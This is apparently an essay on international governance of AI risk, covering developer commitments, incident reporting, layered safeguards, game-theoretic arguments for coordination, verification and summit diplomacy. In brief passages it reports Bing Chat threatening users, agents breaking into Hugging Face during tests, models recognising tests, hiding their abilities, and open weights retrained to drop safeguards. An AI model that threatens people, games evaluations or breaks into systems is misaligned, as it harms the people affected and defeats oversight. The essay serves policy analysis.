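Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, but only a minority cover harms such as large-scale discrimination. Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above the one it applied to Claude Opus 4, so its commitment was least specific for the most dangerous future models.

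All three developers in the biological case responded to a warning rather than a confirmed danger, which shows that the "if" in an if-then commitment can be met before there is proof. But the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release. A company losing customers to a competitor has an obvious reason to read an unclear result generously. If-then commitments would be more reliable if an outside body ran the tests and the company could not change the threshold shortly before a release.

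### Incident reporting and layered safeguards

Incident reporting can make it more likely that proof arrives in time, if developers and users record failures in a standard way and share them. Without a duty to report, much of this knowledge stays inside companies. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

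Incident reporting is more useful for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are frequent, and defenders can learn from each one. A biological attack would be rare and possibly catastrophic, so governments cannot wait for a series of incidents to learn from. They could still collect reports of near misses, such as cases in which a developer closed an account because its user persistently asked for help with a weapon.

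Engineers layer safeguards, an approach they call "defence-in-depth", because they expect each one to fail sometimes. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can add another layer by screening customers and orders.

The benefit of layering safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each stop 90% of harmful attempts. If their failures are unrelated, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 2% of attempts use a method that defeats every safeguard, about 21 in 1,000 get through. DNA screening is valuable because deceiving a chatbot does not help someone get past the DNA supplier's checks.

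One survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3% had any safeguards. Stricter filters on the leading chatbots are less useful if a determined person can use one of these tools instead, though some require more expertise.

Qinghua Lu, a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warns in the Panel's September press release that practices borrowed from fields such as aviation may not be enough for more capable agents. Lu wants assurance to cover both the AI and the system around it. Aircraft designers can assume that a wing will behave the same way in flight as it did in a test, but developers can't safely assume this of a model that recognises tests.

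### Societal resilience

Some attacks will succeed despite these precautions, so the panels also consider how well society can cope with them. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards. A hospital could apply this to cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, isolating infected computers, restoring its records from offline backups and reporting the attack so that others can prepare. Comparable measures for a disease outbreak include early detection, quarantine and stocks of vaccines and medicines.

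Most of these measures are useful even if AI adds little to the risk. Backups also protect against ordinary criminals, and disease monitoring helps in natural epidemics. These benefits lower the net cost C in the calculation. Someone who thinks p is impossible to estimate can therefore support the measures for the same reasons as someone who thinks p is high.

The case for raising standards is particularly strong in cybersecurity, where attacks are already common. Galvin (2026), in *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, reports that experts consulted by the US National Academies want a higher baseline of security across society, including better software, faster responses and more sharing of threat information. Faster responses matter more now that models like Mythos can find hundreds of flaws, because each fix helps only once people install it.

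Resilience measures also have weaknesses. There is little evidence on how well most of them work against AI-related harms, and a vaccine stockpile may not help against a new disease. The benefits of resilience are also spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it. By the end of 2025, industry-linked initiatives had promised tens of millions of dollars for resilience, while AI developers had announced hundreds of billions for data centres.

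## The arguments for coordinating safety measures across borders

A government can stock vaccines or back up hospital records on its own, but other safety measures lose much of their value when only one country adopts them. International coordination means any arrangement by which states align such measures, from shared test methods to binding treaties. The expert panels' reports contain less advocacy for coordination than the statements that accompany them, so it matters which of the two an argument comes from.

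### Who makes the case

In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe problems that are harder to solve without strong coordination, as well as the drawbacks of coordinating. Coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can require long negotiations between countries with different values. The report recommends no policy and calls it an "ongoing challenge" to determine whether and where governments need to coordinate.

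The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI goes further, writing that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards "could mitigate risks by avoiding the race to the bottom" between companies and between countries. This is worded as a claim about effects rather than a recommendation, but the Panel cites no study to support it. The Panel also writes that the opportunity to coordinate global oversight "remains open", which is hard to read as neutral.

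The chairs are less guarded when they talk to journalists. At a press conference on 1 July 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio said the response had to be international because misuses such as cyberattacks are not limited by borders. He and Maria Ressa would not say whether an international body should examine new models before release. Bengio explained that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. But he said that countries without leading models had no chance of managing the challenge alone. When a reporter inferred that this would require some broader initiative, he replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

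Governments and the UN's leadership make the most direct calls for coordination. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called for "shared responsibility and international cooperation" in a foreword to the 2026 Safety Report. In another foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw called cooperation essential, along with fair access to computing power and data. Secretary-General António Guterres, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), drew a "single lesson" from the UN report: governments and citizens will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps advancing without common rules. He told governments, "Do not wait." These are political conclusions, and it would be a mistake to present them as the scientists' findings.

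The most explicit official argument comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN's AI Advisory Body published in September 2024, before the UN Panel existed. The United Nations had chosen the body's 39 members from more than 2,000 nominees. The body proposed creating the Panel and, unlike the Panel, had a mandate to recommend policy. It argued that rules on AI must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and rights, to deal with incidents that involve several jurisdictions, and to help countries learn from one another.

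*Governing AI for Humanity*, the September 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, made modest proposals. Besides a scientific panel, it recommended a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials and researchers, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The body considered an international agency for AI but decided not to recommend one at the time. It said that monitoring, verification and enforcement might follow if the risks became more acute. According to the OECD (2025), the recommendations helped to inspire the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted that month.

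Five arguments for coordination run through these texts. They support different kinds of agreement, and some need much stronger evidence than others.

### Harms that cross borders

Developers in a few countries build models that people use almost everywhere. When a model fails or a criminal misuses it, the victims may live in a country that has no authority over the developer. That country therefore needs some arrangement with the developer's government.

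The argument also explains why the developer's own government may do too little. Suppose a safety test costs 10 and prevents harm worth 6 at home and 9 abroad. The test is worth 15 to the world, but a government that counts only harm to its own citizens will not require it. Foreign governments could change this by sharing the cost or by promising to require similar tests of their own developers.

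Bengio and colleagues add that many applications in healthcare, finance and education depend on the same small number of models. A fault in one model can therefore appear in many countries at once. Even models developed separately by different companies may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

However, governments already regulate many foreign products through national law. A country can set conditions for selling an AI system in its market, wherever the developer is based. For example, the EU will require providers that put high-risk systems on its market to report serious incidents. A biased hiring tool or a misleading medical chatbot harms people in a particular place, and the authorities there can often act without waiting for a treaty.

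Market rules work less well against harms that don't involve a sale. A criminal can attack a foreign hospital with AI without seeking approval, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a company's internal tests. Small countries also have less influence, since a developer may leave their market rather than change its product. The argument therefore gives good grounds for coordination on cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, but much weaker grounds for a common rule on every use of AI.

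### Competition that lowers safety

Testing a model takes time, and a developer that delays a release may lose customers to a less careful rival. Many governments see AI as strategically important and are reluctant to slow their own developers if they think other countries have no comparable rules. If they all set weaker requirements as a result, they end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. An agreement on common standards would let each government set stricter requirements without putting its own developers at a disadvantage.

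Nobody has measured how much competition has lowered safety. Bengio and colleagues write only that firms and countries "may" face this trade-off. There is also some evidence against it. Customers want reliable products, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, and Anthropic limited access to Mythos although a wider release would presumably have earned more money.

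Commercial motives protect people best against failures that customers notice. They offer less protection to the victim of a fake pornographic video, who bears most of the harm but is not the developer's customer. Voluntary restraint can also end when a competitor catches up, and there is little evidence yet on how well common safety measures hold up over time. A race between companies is therefore a reasonable concern, even though some have behaved well so far.

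### The race as a game

A simple model from game theory shows what an agreement would have to achieve. Two states, A and B, each choose strict or lax safety rules for their developers. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3. If both are lax, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both have less trustworthy systems. If only one is lax, it gets 4 by moving ahead and its rival gets 0. The table gives A's result first:

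| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If state B has strict rules, state A gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If B is lax, A gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose lax rules and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict does not help by itself, because each state does better by breaking it.

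Now suppose that accidents do not stay in the country that causes them. If either state is lax, or both are, each loses 2 in expected accidents:

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A is lax | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B is strict, A now does better by being strict too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. But if B is lax, A still does better by being lax, with a payoff of −1 instead of −2, because the accidents will happen anyway and A gains nothing by also falling behind. It is now stable for both states to be strict or for both to be lax, and which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other.

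This can be made more exact. Let c be the expected cost of accidents to each state, and p the probability that the other state will be strict. Being lax always brings a competitive gain of 1. It causes extra accidents only if the other state is strict, so its expected cost is p × c. Strict rules are the better choice when:

p × c > 1

If c is 2, strict rules are worthwhile for a state only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will adopt them too. This threshold falls to 25% if c is 4 and rises to 80% if c is 1.25. If c is 1 or less, strict rules are not worthwhile even if the state is certain that its rival will adopt them.

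Evidence and verification therefore have different effects. Research on accidents can change a government's estimate of c, and inspections can raise p. Without evidence of danger, complying with a treaty would require states to act against what they see as their interests. If two states have that evidence but no assurance about each other, both may stay lax and become more frightened.

In this model, governments also have a reason to assess the evidence jointly. Suppose A's scientists put c at 4, but B's government puts it at 0.5. B will be lax whatever A does. A knows this, so it will be lax too, despite believing that the danger is serious. For both to adopt strict rules, each government has to accept that c is high and know that the other accepts it. A report by experts from both countries is better suited to creating this shared understanding than a secret study in either capital. But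 the evidence could also lower the estimate of c, which would weaken the case for strict rules.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that one lax state causes as much danger as two. If each lax state instead adds its own accidents, which reduce both sides' payoffs by c, then a state that is lax always gains 1 and loses c, so strict rules are the better choice whenever c is above 1, even against a lax rival. This version fits ordinary cybercrime, where every badly protected model adds some attacks. The original assumption fits a catastrophe that a single developer could cause. Assurance about rivals is therefore most important for the most extreme risks, where the evidence is also weakest.

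Trust is harder when more states are involved. If one state depends on seven others, and each is 90% likely to be strict, the chance that all seven are strict is about 48%, which is slightly too low when c is 2. Frontier development is concentrated, which helps. The UN Panel reports that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States in 2025 and 15% was in China, so an agreement between those two governments would cover most of it.

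The numbers in the game are invented, and real states can choose more than once. They can start with small commitments and withdraw if the other side cheats. Repeated dealings make cooperation easier, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

### Open-weight models and the least strict country

A country's rules bind only the developers within its reach. If a developer elsewhere releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a criminal can use that model instead. Firms can also move to places with looser rules, a practice Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. Strict countries therefore have an interest in the rules of the least strict country that has a capable developer.

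Open-weight models make this problem especially hard. Anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on a private computer and retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a dangerous model, which deters casual users, but they cannot delete copies people have already made. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. The UN Panel describes developers' ability to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary ones.

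Developers of such models are also based in more countries than those of the leading closed models. The Panel lists DeepSeek and Qwen from China, Mistral from Europe, Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, GigaChat and YandexGPT from Russia, and projects in India, Japan and South Korea. Few of these are at the frontier, but an agreement that covered only the leading developers would still have to account for any others that reached the same level a year or two later.

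The best argument against international limits on open-weight models is how useful these models are. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but an open-weight one lets a university or a small company build on others' work. Developers can adapt it to a neglected language. A hospital can run it without sending patients' records abroad, and no foreign company can later withdraw it. Outside researchers can study it more thoroughly than a closed model and may find flaws that its developer missed. Limits would therefore harm poorer countries most, although those countries had little part in creating the danger.

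A single release undoes only the safeguards built into the model. A supplier of synthetic DNA can still refuse a suspicious order, and a bank can still ask for a second proof of identity. The relevant measure is therefore the marginal risk of the release.

These points count heavily against a general ban but less against shared conditions for release. Governments could agree to require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and to test versions deliberately retrained for harmful use as well. OpenAI ran such a test on its gpt-oss models in 2025 and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its high-capability thresholds. Developers could also release a model to gradually larger groups, or remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that removing this material can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences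 added later.

An agreement would still need a threshold, since the same conditions would be pointless for a weak model and perhaps inadequate for a very dangerous one. Countries may set it differently because they accept different levels of risk. A threshold for deliberate releases also wouldn't prevent theft. Research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, so a strict country's best closed model could be stolen and circulated without its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights by December 2025. Countries may find it easier to agree on security for data centres than on openness, because no government wants its developers' models stolen.

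### Testing and incident data as shared goods

Countries can share knowledge of how AI systems fail without using it up. Once someone has paid to develop a good test, other governments can run it at little extra cost. But companies hold most of the relevant data, and each has reasons to keep its failures private. Governments would therefore learn more if they pooled test methods and incident reports and all required companies to contribute.

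The UN's AI Advisory Body calls pooled scientific knowledge a "global public good". It proposed that states voluntarily share information about AI incidents too large for their own agencies to handle. It also recommended a register of definitions and standards. Standards organisations disagree on the meaning of basic words such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", so two countries may both report that a model is safe and mean different things.

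Pooling incident reports across countries is most valuable for rare failures. Suppose a certain fault in a medical chatbot injures one patient a year in each of ten countries. Each health ministry would see an isolated accident unless it could check an international database and find the ten similar cases. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already maintain databases of AI incidents. But the UN Panel notes that there is no common standard for analysing how people use AI without exposing private information.

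Sharing incident reports and test results can also cause harm. A detailed report on how agents broke into a network is useful to the next attacker, and the results of biological tests could do more harm. Companies may record less if they expect their reports to reach a rival government. If every country uses the same tests, they will all miss any danger those tests don't detect, and developers may learn to train their models to pass those particular tests.

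Careful design would address most of these problems better than keeping everything secret. Aggregate figures can be public while only a few trusted testers see the dangerous details. Countries can share methods and results without all using the same test. Ressa said at the press conference that independent evaluators need access to data in a way that protects users' privacy.

This argument requires less of rival states than the others do. A government can learn from a shared test even if another government uses it badly, and publishing a method for finding bias or unreliable answers gives rivals little advantage. Some states will take more than they contribute, which leaves fewer tests and methods to share but does not make joining dangerous. The panels' own experience also supports this argument best, since gaps in company data limit almost everything they write.

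### States that cannot test what they use

Most governments depend on AI systems they did not build and cannot inspect. They lack the staff and computing power to test the systems themselves, and tests done elsewhere may not cover their languages and local conditions. These governments need access to shared testing and a say in setting the standards that developers will apply in their countries.

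People who make this argument often cite the 118 countries that are outside the main discussions on governing AI. The UN Panel takes this number from a 2025 UN trade and development report, but the UN's AI Advisory Body used it a year earlier. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent non-UN initiatives and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 took part in none. It deliberately left out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two UN General Assembly resolutions.

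The figure is therefore good evidence that a few countries dominated those seven initiatives. It does not show that 118 governments had no international forum at all, and it predates the UN's Global Dialogue, which is open to every member state. It also does not measure the ability to test models, since a country can sign a declaration without employing any testers. The shortage of technical staff, which affects most advanced economies too, is better evidence about that ability, and so is the Advisory Body's 2024 finding that none of the 100 largest computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country.

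An episode in 2026 showed how dependent even rich customers can be. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Within hours the company had disabled them for every customer. A reporter at the UN press conference on 1 July said that the government had restored access the night before. Any foreign hospital or ministry that relied on those models had no say in the cutoff or the restoration.

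A sceptic can accept these arguments and still doubt that a global forum would help. Taking part in talks in Geneva does not give a health ministry people who can test a chatbot. The United States has little reason to let other countries decide who may use American models. A small country might get more from a contract with an existing AI safety institute, or from joining its neighbours to hire a few good testers, than from years of talks among more than 190 governments.

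That is a good argument for starting with regional institutes and staff exchanges, both of which the UN Panel mentions. But countries with few testers can also contribute, because safeguards are weaker in some languages than in English, and testers who speak Tigrinya or Kinyarwanda can find gaps that a laboratory in California would miss. Leading countries that fund this work would get useful information in return, which is a more dependable motive than generosity.

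The UN's AI Advisory Body also argues on moral grounds that equity demands a meaningful role for more people in decisions that affect them. No scientific panel can prove or refute this claim, and it would remain a reason to include more countries even if their participation made no model safer. It is therefore clearer to present it as a moral claim than as a finding about risk.

### Rivals may cheat

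Assurance matters because a state that follows the rules while its rival secretly ignores them gets the worst result in both versions of the game. Governments that see AI as a source of military and economic power will therefore want proof that their rivals are complying, but methods for providing it are immature.

The word "verification" has two meanings here. The UN Panel uses "AI verification" to mean checking whether a system works as intended, and calls this an open challenge. Verifying an agreement means checking whether a state has kept its promises. The two are connected because an inspector must know what a model can do to tell whether it exceeds an agreed limit.

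Researchers have studied several things that inspectors could examine, mostly for other purposes. Each has an advantage and an obvious way around it:

| What inspectors could examine | Why it might work | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips | Spread training across many smaller sites |
| The size of training runs | Leading models need enormous computing power | Use more computing power after training, or copy a stronger model's abilities by distillation |
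| A model's behaviour in tests | It bears directly on the danger | Present a different model, or one that recognises the test |
| The origin of a released model | Hidden patterns in the weights can identify it | Modify the model until the pattern disappears |

Chips are the most promising place to start coordinating. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan produces the leading chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs them. Each has at least 80% of its global market, which makes large purchases hard to hide. But counting chips shows how much computing power a state has, not how the state uses it. Developers are also running early experiments with training a model across scattered sites, which could make even the counting less useful.

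To judge whether a closed model's outward behavior is misleading, evaluators may need to see its internal computations. A developer that gives foreign inspectors this access also gives a foreign government a chance to steal the model, and states may refuse inspections for that reason alone. Agreements would need ways to answer inspectors' questions without revealing the model's weights, and governments that deeply distrust each other would have to accept those methods.

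Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. In the version of the game without accidents, a state raises its payoff by 1 if it is lax while its rival is strict. Suppose inspectors catch it with probability d, and it then loses F through sanctions or lost access to chips. Cheating leaves the state worse off on average if d × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 4, a detection rate just above 25% would be enough. But a state with a decisive lead in AI might not fear the penalty, so inspectors have to detect cheating before the state gains that lead.

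This timing problem also affects the plan of the UN's AI Advisory Body, which defers monitoring and enforcement until the risks become more acute. Waiting avoids building an expensive system for a danger that may never come. But reliable inspections could take years to develop, so if work on them begins only in a crisis, they may come too late. Governments that are not ready to sign a treaty could still pay for research on how to verify one, without giving up much freedom of action.

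### What early uniformity could cost

Countries learn from one another's mistakes only if they try different things. The UN Panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. If nobody knows which rules work, a global agreement could spread a bad rule everywhere.

Suppose any given rule has a 30% chance of working. If five countries each try a different rule, and the rules succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Other countries can then copy the successful one. If all five adopt the same rule, the chance of success stays at 30%.

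Sensible rules can quickly become outdated. Some governments, for example, apply stricter requirements to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but these training-compute thresholds do not count the extra computing power that newer reasoning models use when they answer. A national regulator can revise its threshold, but changing a treaty would require every party's consent.

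However, countries learn little from trying different rules if nobody can compare the results. If one country counts every false answer as an incident and another counts only deaths, nobody can use their figures to judge whose rules are better. National variety in rules therefore works best with common definitions and measurements, which are among the easiest things to coordinate. Variety is also less attractive where one failed experiment could harm everyone. Countries can reasonably try different rules for AI in schools, but a mistake with a model that helps people make biological weapons would also endanger other countries.

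Global rules could also protect the companies that are already ahead. The cost of legal staff, audits and security is a small part of a leading developer's budget but could be prohibitive for a new competitor. Established companies also know the most about the technology and can help write rules that suit their own methods. Governments can limit this effect by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models. Few firms at that level are small. Bengio and colleagues report that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that at this rate the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

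States can entrench themselves in the same way. If the leading countries agreed that nobody may train a model beyond a certain level, those already close to it would keep their advantage. A country catching up would see the rule as a way of holding it back. This objection is difficult to answer with evidence about risk, since the rule could make the world safer and still be unfair. The leading countries would probably have to offer something in return, such as access to models, computing power or testing.

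### Whether institutions set the pace

The case for urgent coordination usually assumes that rapid gains in capability will soon transform society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) question whether rapid gains would transform society that soon. All three contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, so they raise this doubt knowing the panels' evidence.

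Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it a transformative technology, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast it transforms society. Their main example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. They think the analysis should begin with how to make trials faster without making them unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

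Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models. If the gap persists, time horizons on well-defined software tasks will be a poor guide to how soon AI can speed up its own development.

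If institutions slow the effects of AI, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, governments have more time than capability charts suggest, and can use some of it to find out which rules work. If highly capable models remain widely available, as they expect, agreements to stop their spread will protect people only for a while. They want a broad set of defences centred on societal resilience. In the game's terms, resilience lowers the damage from other countries' accidents, and a state can build much of it without trusting other states.

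Resilience does not remove the need for coordination, though. Lowering c also weakens each state's incentive to be strict, so a country that feels well protected may care less about the accidents it causes elsewhere. Poorer countries will find it harder to protect themselves, and many defences work better with shared warnings. A hospital can install a security patch sooner if another country reports the attack that made it necessary.

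The view that institutions set the pace is also more convincing for AI's benefits than for some of its dangers. A hospital has to train staff, satisfy regulators and change its procedures before AI improves its care. A criminal group has no such obligations, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no institution to adopt them. Slow adoption may give governments years to agree on AI in medicine or employment, but they have much less time to agree on how to warn each other about attacks.

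## What governments have agreed, and what they have refused

Governments have agreed most readily to measures that require little of them. Since 2023 they have signed declarations, tested models together and started regular talks on AI. Rules that courts can enforce still come almost entirely from national, state and EU law, and no treaty limits the capabilities of the models developers may build.

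### Summit declarations

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the United States, China and the EU signed a declaration calling for cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. At the Seoul summit six months later, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* notes that both summits produced broad agreement but avoided binding rules.

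Each summit still led to something outsiders can check. The Bletchley summit led to the Safety Report, and many companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. By publishing the frameworks, the companies kept a promise, but this doesn't show that their models are safer.

The agreement broke down in Paris in February 2025, when the United States refused to sign a declaration calling for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical, sustainable and safe. The declaration was not binding, although Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* calls it a treaty in its headline. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that regulation could "kill a transformative industry". According to Axios (2025), he also said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

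Britain also refused to sign, as Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reported, but for a different reason from the United States, which feared regulation. The British government later said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China both signed the closing declaration, which again relied on voluntary measures. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) records a session there on the Safety Report, in which Singapore's minister Josephine Teo explained why a small country should care about such talks by comparing AI to aviation. Singapore builds no aircraft, she said, but it could not run a major airport without safe ones. She also warned that badly targeted rules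 could give citizens a false promise of protection. A declaration could also mislead people if they take the signatures as proof that someone is checking the models.

Declarations can also weaken over time. Lawfare describes how the G7 group of large advanced economies moved from early enthusiasm about AI to growing concern about safety, then back to messages about prosperity.

### Shared research priorities

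The Singapore Consensus is more specific than a summit declaration, but experts rather than governments wrote it. Singapore brought researchers together in April 2025 to agree on which AI safety problems most needed work, and again in May 2026 to update the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The 2025 version grouped research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version added societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Its companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it.

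The list of contributors shows how far cooperation can go without a diplomatic agreement. It includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Officials from Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and the EU also took part, as did researchers from a Chinese state academy. No contributor is listed as working for a US government agency. The contributors all took part as individuals, so their involvement does not commit the companies they work for to anything.

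One argument for international coordination is that research on managing AI's risks is often in every country's interest and does little to weaken any country's competitive position. This is plausible for research on better ways to detect models that hide their abilities, which would help both China and the United States. It is less true of research on cyber defence, since the same work can reveal how to attack.

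The writers hope that the list of priorities will inform funding, but nobody has promised a sum or a deadline. They also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. OpenAI, for example, already had monitors that it had not switched on, a problem that more research would not have solved.

### Joint testing by AI safety institutes

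AI safety institutes, unlike summits, can run the same test on the same model and compare results. Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they agreed on a mission statement committing them to seek a common technical understanding of risks and remedies. They also wanted to avoid duplicating one another's work.

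The members have since run several joint exercises. One tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and another dealt with AI agents. The exercises are small, but they address a gap the panels had identified, that most safety tests are in English. Testers also learn where their methods give different answers, which matters if governments are ever to rely on one another's results.

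At the New Delhi session, Adam Beaumont, director of Britain's AI Security Institute, described Inspect, a free software framework that anyone can use to run their own evaluations. He wants a broad group of independent evaluators, like the auditors who check company accounts.

Unlike auditors, who have a legal right to see the accounts, the network has no power to demand a model from a developer or to delay a release. China was not among its founders. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the work fairly well and is probably easier to accept for an American administration that dislikes talk of safety.

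### Standing talks

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the only regular forum on AI open to every UN member. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the Panel supplies evidence, which states, companies, universities and civil society can discuss at the Dialogue.

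This is a real change for countries that had taken no part in earlier initiatives. But the Dialogue has no power to make rules, and it meets for two days a year, which leaves little time to negotiate any. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) finds that governments and companies are still divided about the risks, what safeguards those risks require and who should set them.

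Talks between the United States and China may matter more for the most dangerous systems than broader negotiations, because most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in these two countries. In late September 2026, after a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that a separate dialogue on risks and benefits would follow in November.

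The two governments announced the deal in slightly different words, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", and China called it a dialogue on AI. President Donald Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the same technology, so the American wording does not imply an agreement about machines that surpass people.

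Such a channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing could ask whether the attack was deliberate before deciding how to respond. But the agreement does not oblige either country to prevent such an incident, and the announcements did not define what counts as an incident.

### Binding law

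The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the nearest thing to a global treaty. The EU, Britain and the United States, then under President Biden, signed it on the first day. It requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, mostly through their own legislation. It does not set test standards for frontier models, and it lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

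The EU's AI Act is more demanding. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those who make the most capable models. It applies to any company that offers a model in the EU. Jacob Helberg, a senior official at the US State Department, said in April 2026 that the EU's rules were driving American companies away.

In the United States, the states have acted first. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes similar laws in California and New York on how developers disclose their safety practices, and related bills in seven other states. Most leading American developers are based in California, so a law there can affect models that people use worldwide. Other governments benefit from these disclosures without signing an agreement, but they had no say in what the law requires.

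### What the United States refused, and why

The General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025 without a vote. Six months later, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote, which is a reason not to call the result a worldwide agreement.

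The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate", as quoted in Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

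This misdescribes the two bodies, because the Panel may not recommend policies and the Dialogue cannot adopt rules. It is more reasonable as a worry about what might follow. The climate panel's assessments became the basis for treaty negotiations, and Secretary-General António Guterres has since called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight.

The US administration's objections go beyond the UN. *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (Nextgov, June 2026) reported Helberg's view that the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies". In its July 2025 AI plan, the administration complained that international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. Helberg saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks,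 threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but said the administration had not decided how to do so.

The US government does not object to all testing. That same week, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the federal government early access to new models so it can review them for security risks. Compliance is voluntary, and the results stay within the United States.

The United States also withdrew its support from the Safety Report. Thirty countries nominated advisers to the 2025 edition. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29, along with the UN, the OECD and the EU. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

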